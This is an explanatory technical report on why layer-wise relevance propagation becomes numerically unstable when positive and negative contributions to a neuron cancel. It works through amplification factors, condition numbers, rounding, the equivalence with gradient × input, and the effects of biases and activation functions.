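# Numerical instability in relevance propagation when positive and negative contributions cancel

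## How relevance propagation divides a prediction among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. It starts from an output of the network, such as its score for the class "cat", and works backward through the layers, splitting that number among the neurons of each layer until every input, such as each pixel of an image, has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for neural networks and an older family of image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The splitting involves dividing by a number that can be close to zero, which may make the shares far larger than the prediction itself.

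LRP was first used on photographs and handwritten digits, but recent work applies it to language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* examines it in a 2025 comparison, and *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons tied to particular languages. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images and sound, to measure how much an answer depends on the picture and how much on the text. By shifting relevance toward the picture during generation, they raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in an image.

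### Attribution and heatmaps

LRP is one of many attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as dividing one prediction into a contribution for each input feature. They distinguish it from explanation in general, which can also take the form of a rule or a comparable example, and from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) formalize the task in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes N inputs, x_1 to x_N, and produces several outputs. The user picks one output, usually the score of the correct class, and the method returns one number for each input, R_1 to R_N. In LRP, these numbers are called relevances.

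One reason for wanting attributions is that a network can be right for bad reasons. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. This would be hard to detect from accuracy figures as long as the test pictures carry the tag too, but it would show up in an attribution that puts most of the relevance on the tag.

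The relevances can be arranged in the shape of the input image to form a heatmap, usually with red for pixels that support the chosen output and blue for pixels that count against it. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4 with an open top. The blank gap at the top receives strongly positive relevance when they explain the network's score for "4", but negative relevance when they explain its score for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. A method that gets the signs wrong is therefore misleading even if it finds the right pixels. Scale also matters, because for some heatmaps Bach and colleagues divide every relevance by the largest absolute value in the image, so one extreme value makes everything else look pale.

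### The basic rule

For a linear model, f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, the relevance of each input x_i is its term in the sum, w_i x_i. In a network with several layers, each neuron computes a sum of this kind but the network as a whole does not, so LRP works with the sums at the individual neurons.

A neuron j takes the activations x_i of the neurons below it and multiplies each by a weight w_ij. The product is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j:

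z_ij = x_i w_ij

The neuron adds up its contributions and a constant, the bias b_j. The result is the pre-activation:

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

An activation function g then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, x_j = g(z_j). The most common choice in this report is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is called active when its pre-activation is positive.

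Now suppose that neuron j already holds some relevance R_j. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, which later papers call LRP-0 or the z-rule, sends each lower neuron i a message in proportion to its contribution:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A lower neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, so it receives several messages, and its relevance is their sum:

R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

The procedure starts at the output layer, where the chosen neuron receives its own value as relevance and all other neurons receive zero. In classifiers this value is normally the score before the softmax, the last step, which converts scores into probabilities. The two formulas then alternate, layer by layer, down to the inputs. Neither formula includes the activation function. An inactive ReLU neuron needs no special treatment because its output is zero, so it contributes nothing to the neurons above and receives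 no relevance from them, provided the denominators for those neurons are not zero.

A small example network has two inputs, x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, two hidden ReLU neurons, A and B, one output neuron, and no biases. Neuron A has weights 3 and 4, so the inputs contribute 6 and 4 to it and its pre-activation is 10. Neuron B has weights 1 and 3, so the inputs contribute 2 and 3 and its pre-activation is 5. Both pre-activations are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output neuron has weight 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so A contributes 6, B contributes 4, and the output is 10.

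On the way back the output neuron starts with relevance 10. It sends A the fraction 6/10, which is 6, and B the fraction 4/10, which is 4. The hidden neurons then divide what they have:

| Neuron | Relevance received | Sent to x_1 | Sent to x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | (6/10) × 6 = 3.6 | (4/10) × 6 = 2.4 |
| B | 4 | (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 | (3/5) × 4 = 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The first input ends with 5.2 and the second with 4.8, and together they make up the output of 10.

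Because all the contributions here are positive, none can exceed their sum, so every fraction z_ij / z_j lies between 0 and 1. No neuron sends down more relevance than it received, and no relevance value could exceed the output, however many layers the network had. A small denominator would do no harm by itself. If A's weights were a thousand times smaller, its pre-activation would be 0.01 instead of 10, but its contributions would shrink by the same factor, and the fractions would still be 0.6 and 0.4.

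### Conservation and the bias

The requirement behind the rule is conservation: the messages that a neuron sends down must add up to the relevance it received.

Σ_i R(i←j) = R_j

If this holds at every neuron, every layer has the same total relevance, and the relevances of the inputs add up to the output. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints without fixing a formula, so several propagation rules can count as LRP. This later allowed stabilised versions.

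Conservation alone does not determine which explanation is right. Bach and colleagues make this point with a linear classifier. Suppose the output is 2, the sum of contributions +3 and −1. The basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and −1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 3 to 1, gives 1.5 and 0.5 instead. Both pairs add up to 2. Bach and colleagues consider the second division unrealistic for many problems, because every input gets the sign of the prediction and none can count as evidence against it. The second division does have a numerical advantage, because its denominator is a sum of absolute values, 3 + 1 = 4, in which positive and negative terms cannot cancel. The basic rule keeps the signs and divides by 3 − 1 = 2.

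Biases complicate conservation slightly. The contributions of neuron j add up to z_j − b_j, while the rule divides by z_j, so the messages add up to

Σ_i R(i←j) = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

A neuron with input contributions of 6 and 4 and a bias of 2 has a pre-activation of 12. If its relevance is 6, it passes 3 and 2 down to its inputs, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. If the bias is −2 instead, the pre-activation is 8 and the inputs receive 4.5 and 3. These sum to 7.5, so the bias adds 1.5 to the relevance the neuron received.

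Papers differ in how they handle the bias's share of the relevance. Bach and colleagues mention that it can be spread over the inputs. Samek and colleagues treat the bias as one more input, with a fixed activation of 1, that absorbs its share, so they describe conservation as approximate in practice. Some papers, including Allouche and Keshet's, write the denominator as the sum of the contributions alone. The messages then add up to R_j exactly, but the denominator is no longer the neuron's pre-activation.

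### Gradient × input and pixel flipping

Gradient × input is a simpler attribution method and the natural one to compare with LRP. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the chosen output S with respect to that input:

R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

Ancona and colleagues illustrate attribution with a linear model of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are the amounts that an extra unit of each investment would add. If someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient × input gives 1,050 and 100, the amounts each has added to the total. For a nonlinear network the product is only an estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and gives an example where it fails.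 Moving two inputs from 0 to −1 switches a ReLU off and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, but both derivatives are zero at the new point, so gradient × input assigns nothing to the inputs that caused the drop. In the worked network above, the derivatives are 2.6 and 4.8, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 5.2 and 4.8, the same values as the basic rule. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The formula for gradient × input contains no division by z_j.

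Pixel flipping tests whether an attribution has found the inputs that the network depends on. It removes pixels in order of relevance, highest first, and records how fast the output falls. A steep fall supports the attribution. Bach and colleagues ran the first version on handwritten digits, with a ReLU network that classified 99.2% of them correctly. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, and they flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Across 1,011 threes and 983 fours, the score of the true class fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance and only very slowly when they flipped those with relevance near zero. Flipping the most relevant background pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

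A sign change makes little sense for photographs, so Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They replaced 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of its area. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve, is the drop in output averaged over all steps and images. Other variants delete words from a text or insert features instead of removing them, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that these variants share the flaws of the original.

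An image with scrambled patches is unlike the training data, so the output may fall just because the image is unfamiliar. Filling the gaps with plausible surroundings helps somewhat. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) did this and still found that with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages derivatives along a path to the input, the output fell most steeply at first and then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small input changes that cause disproportionately large changes in a network's output, and reports no such effect for LRP.

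The test is also limited in detecting numerical instability because it uses only the ranking of the pixels. Multiplying every relevance by a thousand would not change the curve, and an inflated relevance affects the curve only if it moves a pixel to the wrong place in the ranking.

### The denominator

Bach and colleagues used the basic rule without any safeguard in their digit experiments, because safeguards cause relevance to be lost between layers. They got readable heatmaps, but they also note the rule's drawback that messages have no upper bound when z_j is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still guards against this problem in networks that model a chaotic physical system.

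Samek and colleagues, in their 2015 comparison, attribute the instability to the denominator, which may approach zero when the contributions to a neuron cancel. This could not happen in the worked network because every term had the same sign. Trained networks have both positive and negative weights, and often negative biases, so z_j is usually a sum of terms with opposite signs. It can then be close to zero while the contributions z_ij in the numerators remain large.

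## Why a nearly cancelled sum inflates relevance

Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias has two inputs, one contributing +10 and the other −9.9, so its pre-activation is 0.1. If the neuron holds relevance 1, the basic rule gives the first input 10/0.1 = 100 and the second −9.9/0.1 = −99. The two messages add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is about a hundred times as large in magnitude as the relevance the neuron distributes.

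If the second contribution changes from −9.9 to −9.99, a difference of less than 1%, the pre-activation falls to 0.01 and the messages become 1,000 and −999. The neuron's output drops by only 0.09, which would usually make little difference to the layers above, but both messages passed backward grow about tenfold.

If the second contribution falls further to −10.1, the pre-activation is −0.1 and the ReLU neuron becomes inactive. A tanh neuron, which can output negative values, would stay active. With relevance 1, it would assign −100 to the first input and 101 to the second. The first input's relevance would change from strongly positive to strongly negative even though its contribution stayed at +10.

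The example assumes a relevance of 1. In a real network, the layers above determine how much relevance a nearly cancelled neuron receives, and it may be much less than 1.

### The amplification factor

The amplification factor of a neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its messages, divided by the absolute relevance it received. Under the basic rule every message contains the same factor R_j / z_j, so the relevance drops out:

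A_j = Σ_i |R(i←j)| / |R_j| = Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j|

For the example neuron this is 19.9/0.1 = 199. After the change to −9.99 it is 19.99/0.01 = 1,999.

For an active neuron without a bias, the factor depends on a single number. Let p be the total of the positive contributions and n the total size of the negative ones. The pre-activation is p − n, which is positive because the neuron is active, and the absolute values add up to p + n. The cancellation ratio is c = n/p, which lies between 0 (no negative contributions) and 1 (complete cancellation). Dividing numerator and denominator by p gives

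A_j = (p + n) / (p − n) = (1 + c) / (1 − c) = 1 + 2c / (1 − c)

The table keeps the positive contribution at 10 and the relevance at 1.

| Cancellation ratio c | Contributions | Pre-activation | Messages | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 and −5 | 5 | 2 and −1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 and −9 | 1 | 10 and −9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 10 and −9.9 | 0.1 | 100 and −99 | 199 |

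The factor grows slowly at first, reaching 10 when c is about 0.82 and 100 when c is about 0.98. Beyond that, halving the distance between c and 1 roughly doubles the factor. Because c is a ratio, a pre-activation of 0.1 is a warning sign only if the terms that sum to it are much larger.

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive the same expression as a special case of a formula for a stabilised rule. They put the fractions z_ij / z_j into a matrix with one column for each neuron of the upper layer, and add up the absolute values in each column. The largest column total is the maximum factor by which one backward step through the layer can multiply the total absolute relevance, so the neuron with the most severe cancellation sets the limit for the whole layer.

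Neurons with many inputs can easily reach high cancellation ratios. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 contributions, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their absolute values add up to about 800, but the magnitude of their sum is typically only about 32, the square root of 1,000, which gives an amplification factor of about 25. About one such neuron in ten would have a factor above 199, the value for the example neuron. Training makes real contributions far from random, so this is only a rough guide to how often severe cancellation occurs.

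### The condition number of a sum

Numerical analysts know the same quantity as the condition number of a sum. A condition number measures how much a small relative change in the inputs of a computation can change the result, in relative terms and in the worst case. If every contribution changes by at most a fraction δ of its size, the sum can change by at most δ · Σ_i |z_ij|. Relative to the sum itself, that is

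δ · Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j| = δ · A_j

Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, computes the condition number of a sum this way, as the total of the absolute values divided by the absolute value of the total. An example in the Boost documentation adds the first ten million terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The result should be close to the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693147, but single-precision arithmetic gives 0.693137. The condition number is about 22, and the loss of roughly two digits fits the rule of thumb that a sum with condition number 10^k loses about k digits. A neuron with this condition number would have a cancellation ratio of about 0.91.

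The example neuron has a condition number of 199. If each contribution can be off by up to 1%, the pre-activation can be between −0.099 and 0.299, so even its sign is uncertain.

The fraction z_ij / z_j in each message is the relative change in the sum per unit of relative change in one contribution. When the contribution of +10 rises by 1%, to 10.1, the pre-activation doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. This 100% rise is 100 times the relative change in the contribution, which matches the message of 100. The large messages are therefore correct as measures of sensitivity, but they are much harder to interpret as shares of a prediction, which is how LRP presents them.

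### Zero, rounding and ill-conditioning

"Numerical instability" can refer to three different problems with the denominator, and higher precision solves only one of them.

The basic rule is undefined when the denominator is exactly zero. With contributions of +10 and −10, standard floating-point arithmetic returns plus and minus infinity for the two fractions. Adding these, or multiplying either by a relevance of zero, gives "not a number", and so does every later calculation that uses the result. The Boost C++ library returns infinity as the condition number of such a sum. A zero denominator can also occur without cancellation, for example when a neuron has no bias and all its inputs are zero-valued pixels from a black patch. A special case in the code, such as sending no relevance down from these neurons, handles an exact zero but not a small denominator such as 0.01.

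Rounding is a problem because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. In half precision, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, the available numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so a program stores the contribution of −9.99 as −9.9921875. The sum is then 0.0078 instead of 0.01, and the messages are 1,280 and −1,279 instead of 1,000 and −999. The subtraction is exact in this case. Storing the contribution introduced an error of about 0.02%, which grew to 28% in the first message because the leading digits cancelled.

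More precise arithmetic fixes this. In single precision, rounding the same contribution would change the message of 1,000 by less than 0.05. Errors can also arise in the additions, especially with thousands of terms. In *Accurate Floating-Point Summation Part I*, Rump, Ogita and Oishi (2008) explain that the relative error of a computed sum usually stays below the rounding unit of the number format times the condition number. They give an algorithm that returns either the exact sum or one of the two floating-point numbers next to it, however badly the terms cancel. Its computing time grows with the logarithm of the condition number, and it cannot recover digits that a program lost when it stored the terms.

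Ill-conditioning remains even if every calculation is exact. In the example, neither the messages of 100 and −99 nor those of 1,000 and −999 contain rounding error. The two pairs differ so much because one contribution changed slightly, and a little noise in a photograph could cause a change of that size. Two pictures that look the same to a person and get nearly the same score from the network could therefore have quite different heatmaps.

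Higher precision computes the inflated messages more accurately but doesn't make them smaller. It can even produce very large messages where lower precision gives a zero denominator. With contributions of +10 and −9.999, half precision rounds −9.999 to −10, so the sum is zero and the basic rule is undefined. In single precision, the sum is very close to 0.001 and the messages are about 10,000 and −9,999. If the contributions cancel exactly, the denominator is zero at any precision.

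### Why conservation does not help

For a neuron with two inputs and relevance 1, conservation requires only that R_1 + R_2 = 1. The values 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy this equation, and so do 1,000 and −999. More generally, 1 + K and −K satisfy it for any K, however large. Maess and colleagues make the same point about their matrix, whose positive and negative entries can be any size as long as each column adds up to 1.

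Conservation limits the size of the messages only when all contributions have the same sign, as in the earlier worked network. When some fractions are negative, a large negative message can balance a large positive one. A programmer who tests an implementation by adding up the relevances will therefore get the correct total of 1 for the example neuron, whether the messages are 100 and −99 or 1,000 and −999.

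The bias can also make the total wrong. Suppose that the −9.9 is the neuron's bias and that its only input contributes +10. The pre-activation is again 0.1 and the input again receives 100, but the −99 now goes to the bias, which does not appear in the heatmap. The neuron received relevance 1 and passes 100 to its input, because the correction factor for the bias, 1 − b_j / z_j, is 1 + 99 = 100. Adding up the relevances without the bias's share would at least reveal this problem.

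### The first descriptions of the problem

Bach and colleagues comment on the denominator twice in the original LRP paper. When they introduce division in proportion to contributions, using a toy network of seven neurons, they note that the formula needs adapting for a denominator of zero, where it is undefined. After giving the general rule for multilayer networks, they add the warning about inflation, that relevances can become unbounded when z_j is small. They don't mention cancellation in either place.

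Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) identify the cause more precisely in *Analyzing Classifiers*, which extends LRP to Fisher vector classifiers. These older image classifiers describe an image by statistics of many small regions. A list of numbers called a local descriptor summarises each region's appearance. The classifier compares the descriptors with typical patterns learned from the training images and averages the results into one long vector. Some entries of this vector measure how far the descriptors lie above or below a pattern's mean, so descriptors on opposite sides of the mean contribute with opposite signs.

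The original LRP formula for image descriptors assumed that these contributions were mostly non-negative. Bach and colleagues expected the method to be "numerically problematic" when positive and negative contributions cancel and their sum becomes very small. The formula has a special case for entries to which every descriptor contributes zero, where it divides the relevance equally among the descriptors, but this does not cover entries whose large contributions cancel. Bach and colleagues credit the original LRP paper with discussing the problem for neural networks.

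They also point out, as the original paper did not, that dividing by a number close to zero gives weight to otherwise insignificant descriptors. For example, if a sum with relevance 1 has contributions of +10, −9.95 and +0.05, the third contribution makes up only 0.25% of the total absolute size but receives 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, half of the relevance. This is still tiny beside the other two messages, 100 and −99.5, because the basic rule keeps the proportions within one sum. The distortion appears in comparison with other sums. An input that supplies 30% of a sum without cancellation, also with relevance 1, receives only 0.3 and ranks below the insignificant one.

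### What the reader of a heatmap sees

Suppose most pixels of an image have relevances of up to 0.3, and the example neuron gives two other pixels relevances of 100 and −99. Dividing by the largest absolute value turns these two into 1 and −0.99, and turns 0.3 into 0.003. A colour scale with 256 levels has about 128 for positive values, so a pixel at 0.003 is less than half a level from zero. The viewer sees one bright red pixel and one bright blue pixel on an apparently blank background. The two pixels are likely to be close together in a convolutional network, where a first-layer neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image.

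Bach and colleagues warn of a similar effect when they scale each image by its own maximum. In an image that contains none of the classes, a few local features that would otherwise count as noise can dominate the picture. They suggest dividing by the maximum over a whole set of images instead. This helps when all relevances in an image are weak, but it could make things worse when relevances are inflated, because one extreme pixel would fade every heatmap in the set. Capping the colour scale at a lower value makes the faint pixels visible again, but the two extreme pixels then look like ordinary strong evidence.

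When contributions partly cancel at many neurons, the extreme relevance values are scattered over the image. Maess and colleagues show heatmaps of this kind for VGG16, a convolutional network for photographs. The heatmaps were noisy and irregular when the stabiliser was so weak that their rule was close to the basic one. Cancellation at single neurons may not explain all of that noise, since they also point out that the gradients of deep networks can vary sharply between nearby inputs.

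Automatic measures of noise can miss the extremes for the same reason a viewer can. For example, the entropy of a heatmap is low when most of the absolute relevance is concentrated on a few pixels and high when it is spread evenly. Calculating it starts with dividing each absolute relevance by the total. Maess and colleagues found that this step can hide noise when a few pixels have much stronger noise. They found this with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. With little smoothing, its heatmaps were clearly unstable but had low entropy, as would a clean heatmap that highlights a few important pixels.

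## How the inflation compounds or cancels across layers

The example neuron turned a relevance of 1 into messages of 100 and −99. If the contributions to the neurons below it also nearly cancel, the next backward step could multiply those values again, and a deep network has many such steps. The compounding depends on how much relevance each of these neurons receives, which under the basic rule usually shrinks along with the neuron's denominator.

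### One matrix per layer

Multiplying the matrix of fractions z_ij / z_j, here called M, by the relevances of the upper layer gives those of the lower layer, so for a network with L layers

R^(0) = M^(1) · M^(2) · … · M^(L) · R^(L)

Here R^(L) lists the relevances of the outputs and R^(0) those of the inputs. Maess and colleagues write LRP in this form. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) also use it in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* and compare it with the chain rule of calculus. A gradient is also a product of one matrix per layer, each holding the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. LRP replaces these derivatives with other numbers.

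Without biases, every column of M sums to 1, and so does every column of the product. As with a single neuron, this does not limit individual relevances, because positive and negative entries can offset each other.

A limit does follow from the amplification factors. Let A^(l) be the largest factor of any neuron in layer l. Each neuron sends down at most A^(l) times the absolute relevance it received, and when messages of opposite sign meet at a lower neuron, the total only gets smaller. With S as the explained output, applying this to every layer gives

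Σ_i |R_i^(0)| ≤ A^(1) · A^(2) · … · A^(L) · |S|

Maess and colleagues prove this bound and write each factor in terms of the layer's highest cancellation ratio. If that ratio is 0.5 in each of ten layers, the bound is 3^10 (about 59,000) times the output. The multiplier rises to 19^10 (about 6 × 10^12) with a ratio of 0.9, and to about 10^23 with the example neuron's ratio of 0.99.

The total reaches the bound only if, in every layer, all the relevance is on neurons with the largest factor and no messages cancel when they are summed at a neuron. A small made-up ReLU network meets both conditions. It has two inputs, both equal to 1, then nine layers of two neurons each, and one output neuron. Every hidden neuron has weight 10 for the neuron directly below it and −9 for the other one, and the output neuron has weights 10 and −9. Every weighted sum, including the output, is then 10 − 9 = 1.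 In the backward pass, the two neurons below the output receive relevances of 10 and −9. In the next layer down, the relevances are 10 × 10 + (−9) × (−9) = 181 and 10 × (−9) + (−9) × 10 = −180, and their absolute values add up to 361, or 19². After ten steps, the inputs have relevances of about 3 × 10^12 in absolute value, one positive and one negative, which still add up to 1.

### The basic rule as gradient × input

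Most networks stay far below the bound. To see why, suppose that the example neuron feeds an output neuron with weight 1, alongside other neurons. The output neuron's relevance and pre-activation are both S, so it sends the example neuron (0.1/S) · S = 0.1. The example neuron divides this by its own pre-activation of 0.1, so its messages are 10 and −9.9 instead of 100 and −99. If the second contribution changes to −9.99, the amplification factor rises from 199 to 1,999, but the relevance falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the messages hardly change, becoming 10 and −9.99.

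The same offset works at any depth. Write G_j for the derivative of the explained output with respect to neuron j's activation, ∂S/∂x_j. In a ReLU network explained by the basic rule throughout, every neuron's relevance is its activation times this derivative:

R_j = x_j · G_j

This holds at the output neuron, where the relevance is S, the activation is S and the derivative is 1. If it holds in one layer, the relevance of a neuron i in the layer below is

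R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · x_j G_j

For an active ReLU neuron, x_j equals z_j, so the two cancel. Inactive neurons have x_j = 0 and drop out of the sum. What remains is

R_i = x_i · Σ_(j active) w_ij G_j = x_i · G_i

The last step follows from the chain rule, since ReLU has derivative 1 at active neurons and 0 at inactive ones. Repeating the argument down to the inputs gives gradient × input. A program that carries out the divisions must still handle neurons where x_j and z_j are both exactly zero, but gradient × input returns zero there.

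Three papers established the equality. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues followed relevance through two consecutive layers and found that the intermediate activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. They concluded that gradient × input gives the result of the stabilised rule as the stabiliser approaches zero, and so "solves the issue of numerical instability altogether". Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave the proof by induction used above. Their proof also covers max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Both proofs include the bias in the denominator.

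The third proof, by Ancona and colleagues, allows for other activation functions. They showed that LRP is always the input times a modified gradient, in which g(z)/z, the ratio of a neuron's output to its pre-activation, replaces the derivative g′(z). For an active ReLU neuron both are 1.

LRP relevances can stay close to gradient × input even with a fairly large stabiliser. In its study of a chaotic system, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used a network with three hidden ReLU layers and a stabiliser of 0.1, and the LRP relevances had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input.

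Relevances can be huge even though LRP equals gradient × input, because the gradient can be huge. In the constructed network with weights of 10 and −9, the derivative of the output with respect to each input is about 3 × 10^12 in absolute value, so both methods give the same relevances, in the trillions. Under the basic rule, inflation can therefore compound across the layers of a ReLU network only if the gradient explodes, which would also make the network hard to train. Modern methods of choosing the initial weights avoid exploding gradients.

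A rough calculation, not taken from the literature, shows how far the product of the layers' amplification factors can exceed the actual inflation. The example is a fully connected ReLU network with 1,000 neurons in every layer, standard normal inputs, and random weights with variance 2/1,000, a common choice. The absolute relevances of the inputs should add up to about 28, or about 20 times the typical size of the output, whether the network has two layers or ten. Multiplying the typical amplification factors of ten layers would give more than 10^11.

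### Shattered gradients

Gradient × input is finite, but its heatmaps are often noisy, partly because the gradients of deep ReLU networks can differ greatly between similar inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues isolated this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using randomly initialised networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from point to point, resembling Brownian motion. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next.

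Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated that, with standard initial weights, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2^L for a neuron L layers below the output, while the variance of the gradient stays at 1 however deep the network is. Ten layers reduce the correlation to about 0.001. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output, and a path counts only if every ReLU neuron on it is active. They assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs. Each layer then halves the proportion of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, so after many layers the two gradients are sums over almost entirely different paths.

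Shattering, unlike division by a number close to zero, involves no extreme values. If the example neuron is again placed below an output neuron and its second contribution goes from −9.99 to −10.01, the ReLU switches off and the messages jump from 10 and −9.99 to zero. The output changes by only 0.01, and neither message ever exceeds 10 in absolute value. Two similar images can have many neurons in different states, so a pixel's relevance may differ considerably between the two heatmaps, even in sign, although all the values are of ordinary size. A heatmap with this problem tends to look speckled all over, whereas a few inflated values would make the rest look blank. Shrikumar and colleagues' claim that gradient × input solves the instability is correct for the division but not for this noise.

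The theorem applies to networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering but don't specify by how much. They also observed shattering in convolutional networks with real data. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow shattering considerably. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales activations, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.1. The predicted correlation rises to 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's own output by 0.1 before adding the input.

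Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory from which several LRP rules derive, was meant to be more stable than the gradient. It approximates the relevance at each layer by a linear function around a reference point, the root point. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the layer's input, the result again has the form of gradient × input, measured from the root point. They trace the difficulty to the small regions within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with depth, and the gradient can jump at every boundary.

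Multiplication by the input also adds noise. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits and added random noise to the images. Without the noise, the basic rule produced crisp heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were zero and so received no relevance. The heatmaps got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The comparison was preliminary and made by eye, but with only one hidden layer, the network was too shallow for much gradient shattering.

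### When small denominators do harm

A message under the basic rule can also take the form

R(i←j) = z_ij · (R_j / z_j)

The inflation therefore depends on the quotient R_j / z_j, not on the denominator alone. If every layer of a ReLU network uses the basic rule, this quotient equals the derivative G_j, and a small z_j does no harm. The numerical examples below are derived from this formula, and most use the contributions +10 and −9.9 or slight variations.

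The offset fails if a neuron's relevance is not proportional to its activation. Sixt and Landgraf note that Deep Taylor Decomposition assumes this proportionality when it extends its rules to deep networks. Rules that send each lower neuron a message proportional to its contribution preserve it, since every contribution contains the factor x_i. One way to lose it is to spread a neuron's bias equally over its n inputs, as the original LRP paper permits:

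R(i←j) = ((z_ij + b_j/n) / z_j) · R_j

The b_j/n term does not contain x_i. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the example neuron's usual relevance of 0.1. The messages are then 60 and −59.4 instead of 10 and −9.9. If the second contribution changes to −9.99, the pre-activation falls to 0.01, the relevance is 0.51, and the messages jump to 510 and −509.49. Even an inactive neuron would receive the 0.5 and pass it on, with the wrong signs because its pre-activation is negative. Rules that distribute relevance in proportion to squared weights have the same effect on the layers below them, because a neuron's share does not depend on its activation.

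The starting value can break the proportionality too, but less seriously. Many programs start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output instead of its score S. Every relevance is then the usual one divided by S:

R_i = x_i G_i / S

This is presumably why *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes LRP and gradient × input as equivalent "within a scaling factor". A score of 0.01 multiplies all relevances by 100 without changing their ranking or the scaled heatmap, while a negative score reverses every sign.

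Leaving the bias out of the denominator is more harmful. The neuron's activation is still z_j, which includes the bias, but the rule now divides by z_j − b_j, the sum of the contributions alone:

R(i←j) = z_ij · x_j G_j / (z_j − b_j)

Suppose the example neuron has a bias of 5 and G_j = 1. Its activation and relevance are both 5.1, but its contributions still add up to 0.1, so the messages are 510 and −504.9. With the bias in the denominator, they would be 10 and −9.9, and the bias would absorb the remaining 5. Leaving out the bias conserves relevance exactly but inflates the messages by a factor of 51. There is some practical evidence of this in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a GitHub discussion among users and developers of the LRP library Zennit, where one developer observed that VGG networks needed a larger stabiliser when he left out the bias.

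Activation functions with g(0) ≠ 0 cause a similar mismatch. The relevance of a neuron is g(z_j) · C_j, where C_j is the modified gradient described by Ancona and colleagues, and the quotient is

R_j / z_j = (g(z_j) / z_j) · C_j

If g(0) = 0, the ratio g(z)/z approaches the slope of g at zero as z approaches zero, so it stays bounded. Otherwise the ratio grows without bound, because the numerator approaches a non-zero value while the denominator goes to zero. The table gives the ratio for four common functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

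| Activation function | g(0) | g(z)/z at z = 1 | at z = 0.1 | at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.73 | 5.25 | 50.2 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 1.31 | 7.44 | 69.8 |

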